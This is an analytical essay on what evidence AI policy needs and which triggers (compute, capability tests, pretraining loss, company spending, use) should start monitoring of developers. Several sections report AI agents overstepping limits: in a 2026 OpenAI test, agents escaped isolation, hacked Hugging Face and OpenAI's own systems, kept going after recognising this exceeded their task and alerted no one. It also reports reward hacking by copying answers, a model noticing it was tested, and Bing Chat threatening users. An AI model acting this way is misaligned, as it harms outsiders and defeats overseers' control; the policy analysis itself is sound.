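Casper and colleagues agree that policy needs evidence, but they worry that the evidence about AI is biased. A high standard of evidence will therefore be easier to meet for some dangers than for others, regardless of how serious they are.

Companies disclose what suits them. In February 2023, Microsoft released Bing Chat, an AI assistant for browsing the web, which sometimes became hostile and threatened its users. It could not hurt anyone, but other developers could have learned from the technical decisions that led to this behaviour. Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on them.

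Some harms are also much easier to measure than others. Developers can fairly easily train a language model not to make openly hateful statements about a group, but researchers have found that such models still show subtler biases in the words and ideas they associate with different groups. A policymaker who checked only for openly hateful statements might conclude that the problem was solved.

Evidence of safety can accumulate right up to a disaster. The space shuttle *Challenger* completed nine missions before it broke apart in 1986, and Casper and colleagues think that this record contributed to engineers' neglect of safety warnings. But nine successes are weak evidence of safety. If each flight had a 1 in 20 chance of destroying the shuttle, it would still have had a 63% chance of surviving the first nine.

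The people who study AI may also overlook some harms. An analysis of 100 influential machine learning papers from 2008 to 2019 found that they emphasised technical performance far more than users' rights or ethical principles. Most of the researchers come from a few countries, and technology companies employ or fund many of them. Casper and colleagues expect such a community to produce more evidence of AI's benefits than of its harms.

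They say less about biases in the other direction. A researcher can win attention with an alarming result, and a company can advertise its model's capabilities by announcing that the model might be dangerous. These opposing biases don't cancel out predictably, so a government can't correct for them just by accepting weaker evidence. It needs better evidence, preferably from people who don't gain from a particular answer.

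### Tobacco, fossil fuels and forecasts

Industries have often tried to delay regulation by asking for more evidence. Casper and colleagues present three unlabelled quotations that are hard to tell apart and invite readers to guess which is about AI. One comes from a cancer doctor who testified to Congress about tobacco in 1965, another from a 1990 paper against action on climate change, and the third from the 2024 letter about SB 1047.

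This shows that people can use such language to delay action, but not that everyone who uses it is wrong. Someone defending saccharin in 1977 could have said the same things and been right. A government has to look at the evidence that existed at the time to tell the cases apart.

The evidence of tobacco's harm was already very strong when a doctor told Congress in 1965 to wait for "reasonably positive evidence." A year earlier, the US Surgeon General's advisory committee had concluded that an average male smoker had about nine or ten times a non-smoker's risk of lung cancer. There is no comparable count of victims for an AI-assisted pandemic or a permanent loss of control over AI, so tobacco is a poor precedent for those dangers. It is a better precedent for AI-assisted scams, because researchers could count the victims if someone collected the data.

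Fossil fuels are a closer comparison. By the 1980s scientists had measured the rise in carbon dioxide and understood how it traps heat, but most of the damage they predicted was still to come. Ozone depletion is closer still, because the United States restricted a product based on a forecast. Chemists warned in 1974 that gases used in spray cans could destroy ozone high in the atmosphere, and the government banned most of these sprays in 1978. The forecast was right, but scientists did not report the ozone hole over Antarctica until 1985.

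But the ozone forecast relied on chemical reactions that scientists could study in a laboratory, and manufacturers had other ways to make spray cans work. AI forecasts mostly extend trends in test scores. These help predict what the next model will be able to do, but are much less useful for predicting who will misuse it or whether the defences will work. A ban on advanced AI would also cost far more than a ban on some spray cans.

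AI developers also resemble fossil fuel companies in knowing things about their products that outsiders don't. Fossil fuel companies predicted severe harm from climate change in internal reports while misleading the public about it. This parallel doesn't depend on whether the harm has already happened. It supports a duty to disclose more than it supports a ban, because disclosure would have been useful whether the internal reports were alarming or reassuring.

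### Rules that produce evidence

Casper and colleagues divide regulation into two kinds. Substantive rules limit what developers can do with their systems, and process rules limit how they do it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is a substantive rule, while requiring nutrition facts on the packet is a process rule. They accept that scientific uncertainty can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule, but consider it a reason to adopt a process rule sooner, because the rule will help reduce the uncertainty.

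They propose 15 goals for governments, all of which they regard as process rules that don't depend on any particular theory of the danger. Two concern outside scrutiny: a public institute to study AI risks, and independent assessments of frontier systems. Nine would have developers register their models or report information about them, including:

- the model's intended uses and behaviour
- internal risk assessments
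- plans to reduce risks to society
- the effects of the model after release
- security measures
- the computing power used
- procedures for shutting the model down
- serious incidents.

The other four goals are to publish redacted versions of these documents, let courts compare a developer's documents with those of its rivals, protect whistleblowers and label AI-generated content. By the paper's count, in February 2025 the European Union fully met nine of the 15 goals and the United States met one.

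The court comparison is meant to correct companies' incentive not to record problems. Lawyers warn companies that an engineer's email about a possible defect may later help someone sue them, so unless the law requires records, a company may be safer if nobody writes the problem down. If every developer has to keep records and a court can compare them, a company that looked less hard for problems than its rivals would have to explain why.

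That goal is less neutral than the others because a court that penalises a developer for doing less than its rivals is in effect enforcing a safety standard. The goals also differ in how much they burden developers. Casper and colleagues call the downside of registration "practically negligible", which is reasonable, since an unnecessary registration means some extra paperwork. An independent assessment of a frontier model takes far more work and gives outsiders access to sensitive information. A government could therefore adopt some of the 15 goals on very little evidence, but it ought to have more before adopting the most burdensome ones.

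Rishi Bommasani and sixteen other researchers took an intermediate position in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2024). They wanted strong evidence before governments adopted "highly committal policy", but they also called for more research, including a list of risks, studies of marginal risk and a plan that matched policies to circumstances. Casper and colleagues object that these milestones are too vague to tell when they have been reached. They also point out that five of the seventeen researchers had undisclosed ties to companies that regulation might affect.

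Bommasani and others have since made more specific proposals. They would encourage testing before release and have testers state who paid them, how long they had and how much access they got. Large developers would have to disclose more about their safety practices to both governments and the public. Researchers who test models in good faith would get legal protection, because developers can currently ban them under their terms of service for trying to get round safeguards. These proposals overlap heavily with the 15 goals. The remaining disagreement is mostly about how much evidence a government needs before it goes further.

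The 2025 California report, which Newsom commissioned after the veto, accepts simulations, adversarial tests and lessons from other industries as evidence, as well as observed harm. It notes that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would do great damage. But physicists had a reliable theory of the explosion. For AI, each simulation or test needs its own argument that the real world would behave the same way.

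### Deciding in advance

People who disagree about how likely a finding is may still agree on what to do if it appears. A town can decide to evacuate if the river reaches a certain height without settling whether it will flood this year. Holden Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) applies this idea to AI. Under such a commitment, if a model has a specified dangerous ability, the developer must delay it until specified safeguards are in place. Someone who thinks the ability will never appear should expect the commitment to impose little burden.

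Suppose a government wants such a rule for models that might help novices make a biological weapon. Independent researchers recruit people with no laboratory training and ask them to complete a series of tasks with harmless materials. Everyone may use the internet, but only half may also use the model. The rule applies if the people with the model succeed at least 10 percentage points more often and the difference is too large to attribute to chance. The developer must then inform the regulator, block this kind of help and withhold the model's weights until a second trial shows that the safeguards work.

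In a trial with 200 people in each group, 10 succeed without the model (5%) and 30 succeed with it (15%). Allowing for chance, the true difference is probably between 4 and 16 percentage points, so the rule applies. With only 20 people in each group, the same percentages mean one success without the model and three with it. That could easily happen by luck, so the developer doesn't have to do anything. A developer that wanted to avoid the safeguards could therefore support a small trial.

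The government could reverse the burden of proof and require the safeguards unless the trial rules out an increase of more than 10 points. If each group of 200 has 10 successes, the trial rules out an increase of more than about 5 points, so the developer can go ahead without the safeguards. If each group of 20 has one success, the trial can't rule out an increase of more than 10 points, so the developer must add them. Under this rule, the developer benefits from a larger trial. But a regulator using it would be treating a lack of proof of safety as a reason to act, which OSHA was not allowed to do in the Benzene case. The regulator would probably need a law that clearly permitted this.

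Someone also has to notice that the condition has been met and act on it. Sabin (2026) reports in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that a team at OpenAI saw agents getting onto the internet without permission about two months before the July break-in. On June 27 a security tool flagged the agents' activity, and the staff on duty decided they didn't need to stop the test. A commitment to halt any test in which an agent reached the internet without permission, and to find out how it did so before resuming, would have applied from the first sighting.

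The right rule is easier to write in hindsight. A developer that runs thousands of tests may get many alerts, and stopping for each one would slow its work. But delaying one test by a few days is much less harmful than a break-in at another company.

### Cyberattacks

The evidence that AI helps people carry out cyberattacks now includes actual harm. Bengio and colleagues cite a developer's report from November 2025 that attackers had used its models to automate 80% to 90% of the work in an intrusion, with people stepping in only for critical decisions. Criminals can also buy ready-made AI tools on underground markets. In a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA, one AI system found 77% of the flaws the organisers had planted in real software, and some they hadn't planted.

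The Hugging Face break-in in July 2026 went further because the agents worked without human direction. Sabin reports that they ran their own code on 41 of the company's production servers, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private collections of code. OpenAI explains in its technical report that it had isolated the agents from the internet and switched off some safeguards to measure what the models could do. The agents found a previously unknown software flaw and used it to get out. OpenAI also warns that criminals may start to use groups of agents in this way.

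The overall damage that AI adds is much less clear. One source that Bengio and colleagues cite found that the amount of data stolen by ten major families of ransomware (software that criminals use for extortion) had risen by 92.7%. Bengio and colleagues judge that AI contributed only to a limited extent and that other causes probably mattered more. Better detection could also explain some of the recorded growth in attacks.

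The risk that AI helps attackers has therefore moved from potential to known, but the risk that it causes a cyber catastrophe, with dozens of deaths or a billion dollars of damage, is still potential. The July incident adds to the evidence that the early steps towards such a catastrophe can happen, but it provides little evidence about whether a hospital or power company could contain the damage.

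### Biological weapons

The evidence that AI could help someone make biological weapons comes from tests and inference. Models can supply detailed information about dangerous pathogens and expert-level laboratory instructions. Inconclusive tests in 2025 led several developers to add safeguards. Bengio and colleagues say it remains difficult to assess how far practical obstacles, such as getting materials, would still stop someone from making a weapon.

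*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a trial much like the hypothetical one above. Between June and August 2025, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks similar to those needed to build a virus. Only 5.2% of those with AI models completed the core series of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with the internet alone. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, including growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), but chance could explain the differences.

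This result would satisfy even the stricter version of the rule, because it roughly rules out an increase of more than 7 points. But an increase of 7 points would have doubled the success rate, so a rule in percentage points may be too lenient for a task that hardly anyone can do. The trial also tested novices using models from the middle of 2025, so it provides little evidence about later models, or about what a trained biologist could do with one.

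Specialised AI tools for biology, such as programs that design proteins, are a separate concern. According to the Bloomsbury Intelligence and Security Institute's (2026) commentary on the safety report, 23% of the best-performing tools have high potential for misuse, and 61.5% of those are fully open source. About one in seven of the best tools therefore has high potential for misuse and is free for anyone to copy. Only 3% of 375 surveyed tools have any safeguards. These figures don't count attempts to misuse the tools, but they support Newsom's point that a law covering only the largest models can miss dangerous smaller ones.

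The risk that AI helps someone make a biological weapon is still potential. Some of the hazards have appeared in tests, but the best direct experiment on novices did not find a clear effect, and nobody has established how likely an attack is.

### Loss of human control

Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. In their February 2026 report, they judged that existing systems lacked the abilities needed for this. But Bengio, who chaired the report, said in the Transformer interview *Yoshua Bengio* that several concerns had been "only theoretical until this year". By then, researchers had seen early signs of deception and cheating in frontier models.

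The events of summer 2026 provided stronger evidence. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents were involved in the OpenAI incident. They often recognised that hacking real companies was outside their task, and most continued anyway. One reasoned that the task was impossible and that its peers were already hacking. Investigators found only a handful that considered alerting OpenAI and none that alerted it. The article adds that the agents also broke into OpenAI's own systems and could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for its security monitoring tool.

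Anthropic and Meta said their models had also hacked real systems during testing. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), by the UK's AISI, describes a hacking test in which AISI's agents took sustained action against real people that went beyond their task. AISI paused its riskiest tests and resumed most of its work around the end of September, after tightening internet access and introducing real-time monitoring of tests.

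The OpenAI incident has a fairly mundane explanation that doesn't depend on the agents seeking power. They were trying to complete a hacking test, and OpenAI found that its training had sometimes rewarded models for getting results by unintended means. In one example, an agent that was supposed to recreate a program exploited a flaw to access the original, copied the answer and received a reward. This is only partly reassuring, because developers will keep training models to complete difficult tasks, and agents can do real damage while pursuing an ordinary goal.

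Agents exceeding their instructions and harming outsiders is now a known risk, while permanent loss of control remains a potential one. OpenAI detected and investigated what its agents had done, and the incident did not show that they could keep running if people tried to shut them down. Before 2026, the case that permanent loss of control was a danger depended largely on inference from trends. There is now direct evidence for some of the steps that would lead to it, including escape from a test environment and unauthorised cooperation between agents.

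Much of this evidence is available because developers chose to release it. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the work of three outside researchers who spent a total of six days at OpenAI. METR, which evaluates AI models, says OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions, apart from the exceptions noted in its report. In September, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* set out a voluntary system for disclosing unexpected or concerning behaviour and included six reports from the previous six months. That is much more than Microsoft published about Bing Chat. But outsiders can't tell how many other incidents there were, and a rival that published nothing could look safer than OpenAI.

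## What should trigger monitoring: computing power, capability, company size or use?

If every large developer had to report its incidents, a company could no longer look safer than its rivals just by keeping quiet. But a law that requires reports has to define who must send them. Laws use a trigger, a measurable stand-in for the risk, because people often find out that a model is dangerous only by examining it. If a law instead covered anyone who builds a dangerous model, a company that didn't want to report could decide that its own model was safe.

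Drink-driving laws work similarly. They are meant to keep people who can't drive safely off the road, but police measure blood alcohol because they can do it quickly and a court can check the result. The limit therefore rules out some drivers who would have got home safely and allows some exhausted drivers who will crash.

An AI trigger can also err by covering harmless models (false alarms) or leaving out harmful ones (missed dangers). It matters too how much the trigger costs to measure, how early it can be measured and how easily a developer can evade it. Here is a rough comparison of the main candidates.

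| Trigger | False alarms | Missed dangers | Cost | Known | Evasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Many, as large runs become common | Efficient or specialised models | Low | Before training | Fairly hard |
| Dangerous-ability tests | Few, if the tests are realistic | Abilities nobody tests for | High | After training | Test half-heartedly |
| General ability index | Capable but harmless models | Specialised models | Moderate | After training | Fairly hard |
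| Pretraining loss (how well a model predicts text) | Few | Models that improve in later training | Low | During training | Easy |
| Risk estimate | Depends on assumptions | Depends on assumptions | Very high | Usually late | Choose convenient assumptions |
| Company's AI spending | Big firms with harmless models | Small developers | Low | Before training | Split up the company |
| Use | Few | Harm before release | Moderate | After release | Relabel the product |

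An unnecessary report does far less harm than an unnecessary ban, so a monitoring law can use a trigger that covers more than necessary, as long as officials can still read all the reports.

### Training compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argue that training compute is the most suitable measure for identifying general-purpose models that deserve a closer look. They start from scaling laws, which are observed relationships between training compute and how well a model predicts text. Models that predict text better tend to be more capable. More capable models can do more damage if misused, and because people rely on them more, their failures matter more too.

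Compute is also practical to measure. Heim and Koessler calculate that one Nvidia A100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week at full speed. At that rate, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 10,000 of these chips a year. A run that large has to be planned, so a developer knows before starting whether it will exceed the threshold. A company that rents out the chips can confirm the figure without seeing the model. Because so much compute is expensive, the law doesn't affect students and small start-ups. A developer that cuts its compute to avoid the rule will generally get a weaker model.

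Heim and Koessler would use a compute threshold mainly to decide which developers must notify the government and test their models. The test results would determine which safeguards those developers needed. A government could also require some precautions based on compute alone, but they think it should let developers drop any that prove unnecessary. They argue that most rules about AI should not depend on compute at all.

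The computer scientist Sara Hooker published a critique of compute thresholds in 2024. As Heim and Koessler summarise it, she doubts that compute is a good proxy for risk and warns that any threshold may soon be obsolete. They concede that some large models pose little danger, that some small ones pose a lot, and that better algorithms let developers achieve more with less compute. But they reply that Hooker expects too much of a first filter, and that the link between compute and risk might weaken only gradually.

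Hooker's warning about obsolescence looks stronger since 4 December 2026, when Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that most of the Claude models released that year had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP. These included some that had advanced the frontier. Outsiders had assumed much more, according to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026). The total covers the later stages of training as well as the first, according to a clarification on social media reported in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). One reply to that post notes that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models to have used more. Even so, a trigger at 10²⁶ FLOP would have missed some of the best models in the world.

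IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese technology news article, reports that Kaplan's colleague Sam McCandlish said relying on this line alone had left the Hugging Face break-in outside the rules. Since June 2026 Anthropic has supported a line of 10²⁵ FLOPs for large developers. McCandlish expects this to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals, because the company believes it trains its models more efficiently. The proposal is therefore not an obvious attempt to burden competitors.

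Heim and Koessler's advice to count only the compute used in pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text, is also outdated. Later adjustments usually took about 1% as much compute as pretraining, and 14% in the largest case they knew of for a general-purpose model. Developers now use large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earned a reward. If a developer uses 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP for pretraining and another 5 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning, its model exceeds the 10²⁶ threshold only if both stages count.

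### How fast does a compute threshold go out of date?

If training becomes g times more efficient each year, a level of ability that now takes 10²⁶ FLOP will take 10²⁶/gᵗ after t years. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates these gains by scoring models on a common scale of ability and separating improvement due to extra compute from improvement due to better methods. Published estimates of g vary widely, and Barnett gave a range of 3 to 60.

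| Yearly efficiency gain | Compute needed after one year | After two years |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |
| 6 times | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |
| 60 times | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 2.8 × 10²² |

With a sixfold gain each year, the compute needed for a given capability falls from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ in about 15 months. Lowering the threshold to 10²⁵, as Anthropic wants, would therefore make up for about 15 months of progress, after which legislators would have to lower it again.

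The calculation may exaggerate how quickly small developers catch up. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) explains that many improvements help most in large training runs. In the paper's hypothetical example, a technique makes a 10²⁰ FLOP run only 1.1 times more efficient but a 10²⁵ FLOP run four times more efficient. A gain that a leading company measures on its biggest models may therefore shrink considerably for someone training a model a hundred times smaller.

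The number of models that exceed any fixed threshold grows over time. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many released models would exceed two common thresholds by the end of 2028.

| Threshold | Publicly available models, April 2025 | Median forecast, end of 2028 | 90% interval |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | About 30 | 165 | 103–306 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 2 | 81 | 45–148 |

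Kumar and Manning began with the total computing power used for AI. One analysis put its growth at a factor of 3.4 a year, while past training runs suggested 6.3. They gave the lower figure three times as much weight, for a weighted average of about 4.1. They assumed that 40% of this computing power would go into training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028, with the rest going to experiments and to running models for customers.

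Next they divided the training compute among models of different sizes, following the pattern from 2017 to 2023. In 2023, about 90% of it went into models within a factor of ten of the largest, Google's Gemini Ultra. They assumed that the largest model each year would use between 5% and 50% of the total, then filled each size band with simulated models until that band's compute ran out. They varied these assumptions randomly to produce the intervals.

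Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) used a different method and predicted about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ by the start of 2027 (about 10 in its conservative scenario and about 80 in its aggressive one) and more than 200 by 2030.

The number of models that a particular law would cover could differ from both forecasts. Both used Epoch AI's database, which leaves out many smaller models, so they may be too low. But the database relies partly on outside estimates of compute, and Anthropic now says that the estimates for its own models were too high. Epoch AI also treated DeepSeek's V3 and R1 as one model because DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further, but a law might count them as two.

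So a fixed threshold can end up covering more and more models that may turn out to be ordinary, while efficient new models fall below it. Heim and Koessler accept that it isn't obvious whether officials should raise or lower the threshold. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, but evidence that models just above it are safe, or a large number of small developers crossing it, would be a reason to raise it.

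Kumar and Manning also considered a moving threshold that covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. In their median forecast, it would cover a fairly steady 14 to 16 new models a year, which would help an agency plan its staffing. But the threshold is a poor guide to danger, because a model could drop out of monitoring when another developer trains a bigger one. If the largest run grows fourfold in a year, so does the threshold. If training also becomes six times more efficient, a developer just below the new threshold can have 24 times the effective compute of one just below the old threshold.

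### Testing what a model can do

A capability threshold is closer to what governments care about. Evaluators might test whether a model can break into a practice network, guide a novice through laboratory work or carry out AI research by itself, and the law would apply to models that score above a set level. It would cover a dangerous model even if training it took very little compute.

The drawback of a capability trigger is that someone has to run tests before anyone knows whom the law covers. If the trigger is a score on a hacking test, a developer that doesn't run the test won't cross the threshold. The government can require developers to run it, but then it needs another trigger to determine which developers must. Testing also comes late, because the finished model can't be tested until training ends, and by then the developer may already be using it internally or someone may have stolen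 it.

Test scores also depend on the resources a model is given. AISI found that with a larger token limit, models could complete hacking tasks 14 hours long, up from 2 hours. A legal threshold would therefore have to specify the computing budget, the tools and the number of attempts. And tests go out of date. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities that would let AI speed up its own development have become harder to assess.

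A general capability index doesn't depend on any one test. The Epoch Capabilities Index, for example, combines many tests into a single scale by estimating how hard each test is and how capable each model is, so models can be compared even if they were given different tests. An index is useful for spotting a strong model that used little compute, but it can't show what the model is strong at. A small model that is excellent at designing proteins but can't do anything else would get a low score or no score.

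Small differences in index scores can also come from how people ran the tests. On Anthropic's own version of the index, its Fable 5.2 scores 179.4 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scores 176.4. But Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal set-up and OpenAI's in their public one, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an account of Kaplan's article by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. A threshold of 178 would cover Anthropic and exempt OpenAI, perhaps only because of the difference in set-up.

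### Pretraining loss

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a measure that developers can take earlier than any ability test. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued for comparing models by how well they predict text that they haven't seen. A language model gives a probability to each token that could come next. Its loss over a text of N tokens is

loss = −(1/N) × the sum of log p,

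where p is the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. Lower is better. Perplexity is the same quantity on another scale. A model with a perplexity of 4 is as uncertain, on average, as if it had to pick among four equally likely tokens.

Pachocki wanted developers to agree on "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross each limit until researchers could better understand and monitor AI. These limits would restrict development, but perplexity could also be used to trigger reporting. It summarises a model's general ability, it doesn't reach a maximum score as ordinary tests do, and developers know it before reinforcement learning starts. It might even indicate abilities that nobody has thought to test for. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR calling it "a natural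 metric to track".

The measure has been falling faster recently. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) examined OpenAI's figures for 13 models, all measured on code from the company's own files. The logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. In a passage quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a value of around 0.68 to 0.70. OpenAI's unreleased November model was at 0.732. If the recent pace continued, OpenAI would reach that range in two and a half to four months, which is less time than most legislatures need to pass a law.

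Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's figures, but argued that loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit, mainly because it leaves out everything a model learns in reinforcement learning. 机器之心 lists the following losses and scores on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index. Each company measures loss on its own data, so the losses are comparable only within each company.

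| Model | Pretraining loss | Ability score |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3 to reinforcement learning. According to Faisal, Kaplan concludes that loss tends to indicate the least a model can do. A low loss would therefore be a good reason to start monitoring a model, but a high loss would be a poor reason not to monitor it.

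The gap between loss and ability is large in other models too. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* covers 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models with the same perplexity, ability rose by about 6.9 points a year, which is 52% of the 13.3 points a year for the best open models overall (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%). If closed models behave similarly, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov isn't sure that they do, particularly since companies facing a cap would put more effort into the other stages of training.

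Loss is also hard to compare between companies. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, with a total loss of 108, but one company's software splits the passage into 120 tokens and the other's into 180. The loss per token is 0.9 for the first and 0.6 for the second. Anthropic's models do use more tokens per word than OpenAI's, as Davidmanheim points out. Officials could fix this by dividing the total loss by the number of characters, and Ivanov made a similar correction. Officials would also need a shared set of texts that no company had trained on.

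Evasion is a harder problem. A developer could worsen its model's measured loss without making the final product worse, by changing how training ends or by testing on text in an unfamiliar format. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite on any test that contains a Z, however capable it is otherwise. Customers don't choose products for their low loss, so a developer gives up almost nothing by raising it. But to lower its score on a capability index, a developer would have to sell a worse product, cheat or test half-heartedly.

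Kaplan fears that a cap on loss would also push companies towards smaller models with much heavier reinforcement learning, where one badly designed reward can teach a model to cheat. In Anthropic's automated tests for misaligned behaviour, where lower is better, four recent models scored 3.19, 3.10, 2.79 and 2.67, improving as the pretrained model got larger. Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary, in part because the best-scoring model was also the most likely to notice it was being tested. The worry applies much less to monitoring, because a company that might redesign its training to avoid a ban is unlikely to do so just to avoid writing a report.

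### Working back from an acceptable risk

None of these measures shows how much danger is too much. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes deciding that first by setting risk thresholds, which state the greatest acceptable likelihood of a given harm or the greatest acceptable increase in that likelihood. Risk thresholds are a more principled basis for decisions than test scores, but current estimates of AI risk are too unreliable for companies to apply them directly. The paper therefore recommends that companies use risk thresholds to help choose capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds.

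For example, suppose 50 criminal groups a year try to cause a billion dollars of damage with a cyberattack, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of success without AI. The chance that at least one succeeds is then about 0.5% a year. If the government will accept an increase of 0.1 percentage points, it can tolerate a model that raises each group's chance by up to a fifth, to 1.2 in 10,000. Testers can look for a score on hacking exercises that corresponds to that much help and use it as the capability threshold.

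The answer depends heavily on the number of groups. If there are 500 instead of 50, the model may raise each group's chance by only a fiftieth, and the threshold should be far stricter. Nobody knows the number, and estimating an attacker's chance of success from a test score is largely guesswork. The calculation is still useful because anyone who objects to the threshold has to say which number they would change.

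Risk estimates are a poor trigger for monitoring because much of the information they require would come from monitoring. A developer that had to report only if it estimated a high risk could also choose assumptions that kept the estimate low. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung think that regulators should ultimately set risk thresholds, and that these thresholds should guide decisions more directly as the estimates improve.

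### The company instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid many of these measurement problems by regulating companies instead of models. Under their entity-based approach, a law would apply to a developer based on a feature of the whole business, such as its annual spending on AI research and development. The developer's duties would then cover how it manages risk across all its models and research. Bank supervisors similarly look at the whole bank and don't wait for one loan to pass a certain size.

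Kaplan's disclosure strengthens their case. A company could train ten models with 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP each, using 6 × 10²⁶ in total, without ever crossing a threshold of 10²⁶. Kaplan thinks an unrestrained developer might in future stay at the frontier without any single run passing 10²⁶. He still regards compute as perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because companies need so much of it for experiments and for producing training data. Spending on compute appears in a company's accounts even if it never goes into one large run, and more efficient algorithms don't eliminate it as long as companies spend the savings on more research.

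An entity-based trigger also works before a model exists, and it covers models that a company never sells. It should be based on spending on AI rather than revenue. A revenue trigger would miss a start-up with billions of dollars in funding but no product, and it might cover a supermarket chain that trained a small model to predict demand for milk. A spending trigger could still cover harmless work, since a large company may spend heavily on AI for sorting photographs. A developer could also divide its work among several firms, so the law would have to add up the spending of companies under common control.

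The main weakness of a spending threshold is that it misses small developers. The MIT researchers who stripped the safeguards from a Meta model for about $200 would fall far below any sensible threshold, and so would a university laboratory that trained a dangerous biology model. A new company might also build a powerful model cheaply by copying published methods. Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach suits dangerous abilities when they first appear at the frontier, where only rich companies can work, but it does little about those abilities a year or two later, when many people can afford them.

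### How people use the model

A trigger based on use applies when someone uses AI for a listed task, such as screening job applicants or controlling a power station. It covers small models as well as large ones, and produces few false alarms because the listed tasks can plainly hurt people. It also puts the duty on whoever can see the effects.

But a sector rule applies only once somebody deploys the model in that sector. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking part in a test by their developer, OpenAI, and no customer was using them. A rule for AI in healthcare or lending wouldn't have covered the test, however strict it was. Such rules also wouldn't cover the theft of a model's weights before release.

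The period before a model's release can be long, and companies do much of their riskiest work then. 机器之心 reports that by August 2026 Anthropic had an internal model with a loss of 0.238, almost the same as the 0.237 of Fable 5.2, the best model it had released by early December. In November its best internal model scored 186.3 on the ability index, compared with 179.4 for Fable 5.2. A government that monitored only released products would have seen weaker models than the ones the company's staff were using.

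Counting users has the same problem with timing. Heim and Koessler suggest using it alongside compute, because a fault in a model with a hundred million users can hurt more people than the same fault in one with a thousand. It suits harms that grow with the number of users, such as bad medical advice, but it's nearly useless for cyberattacks, which need only a few skilled users.

### A cheap filter followed by a closer test

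Most serious proposals combine triggers because the cheap, early ones are crude and the accurate ones are slow and expensive. Heim and Koessler's design uses computing power to select which models to examine, then capability tests to determine what the developer has to do about them.

Suppose 10 of 1,000 new models are dangerous, and a close examination costs $1 million per model, detects 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. Examining all 1,000 would cost $1 billion, find 8 of the dangerous models and wrongly flag 99 safe ones. If a filter first selected 100 models, including 9 of the dangerous ones, examining only those would cost $100 million, find about 7 dangerous models and wrongly flag about 9 safe ones. The government would save $900 million but miss about one more dangerous model.

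If the filter goes out of date and the 100 models it selects include only 5 of the dangerous ones, the examination finds 4. Even a perfect examination would find only 5, because officials never look at the others. The filter should therefore select models broadly, since the examination can rule out the false alarms.

The models a law covers depend on how it combines two filters. Suppose that a compute threshold and a spending threshold each catch 80% of dangerous models and 10% of harmless ones, and that their mistakes are independent. A law that requires both thresholds to be met will cover only 64% of the dangerous models and 1% of the harmless ones. If meeting either threshold is enough, the law will cover 96% of the dangerous models and 19% of the harmless ones. Requiring both makes sense for a heavy duty such as an outside audit, while requiring only one is better for registration, which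 burdens developers much less.

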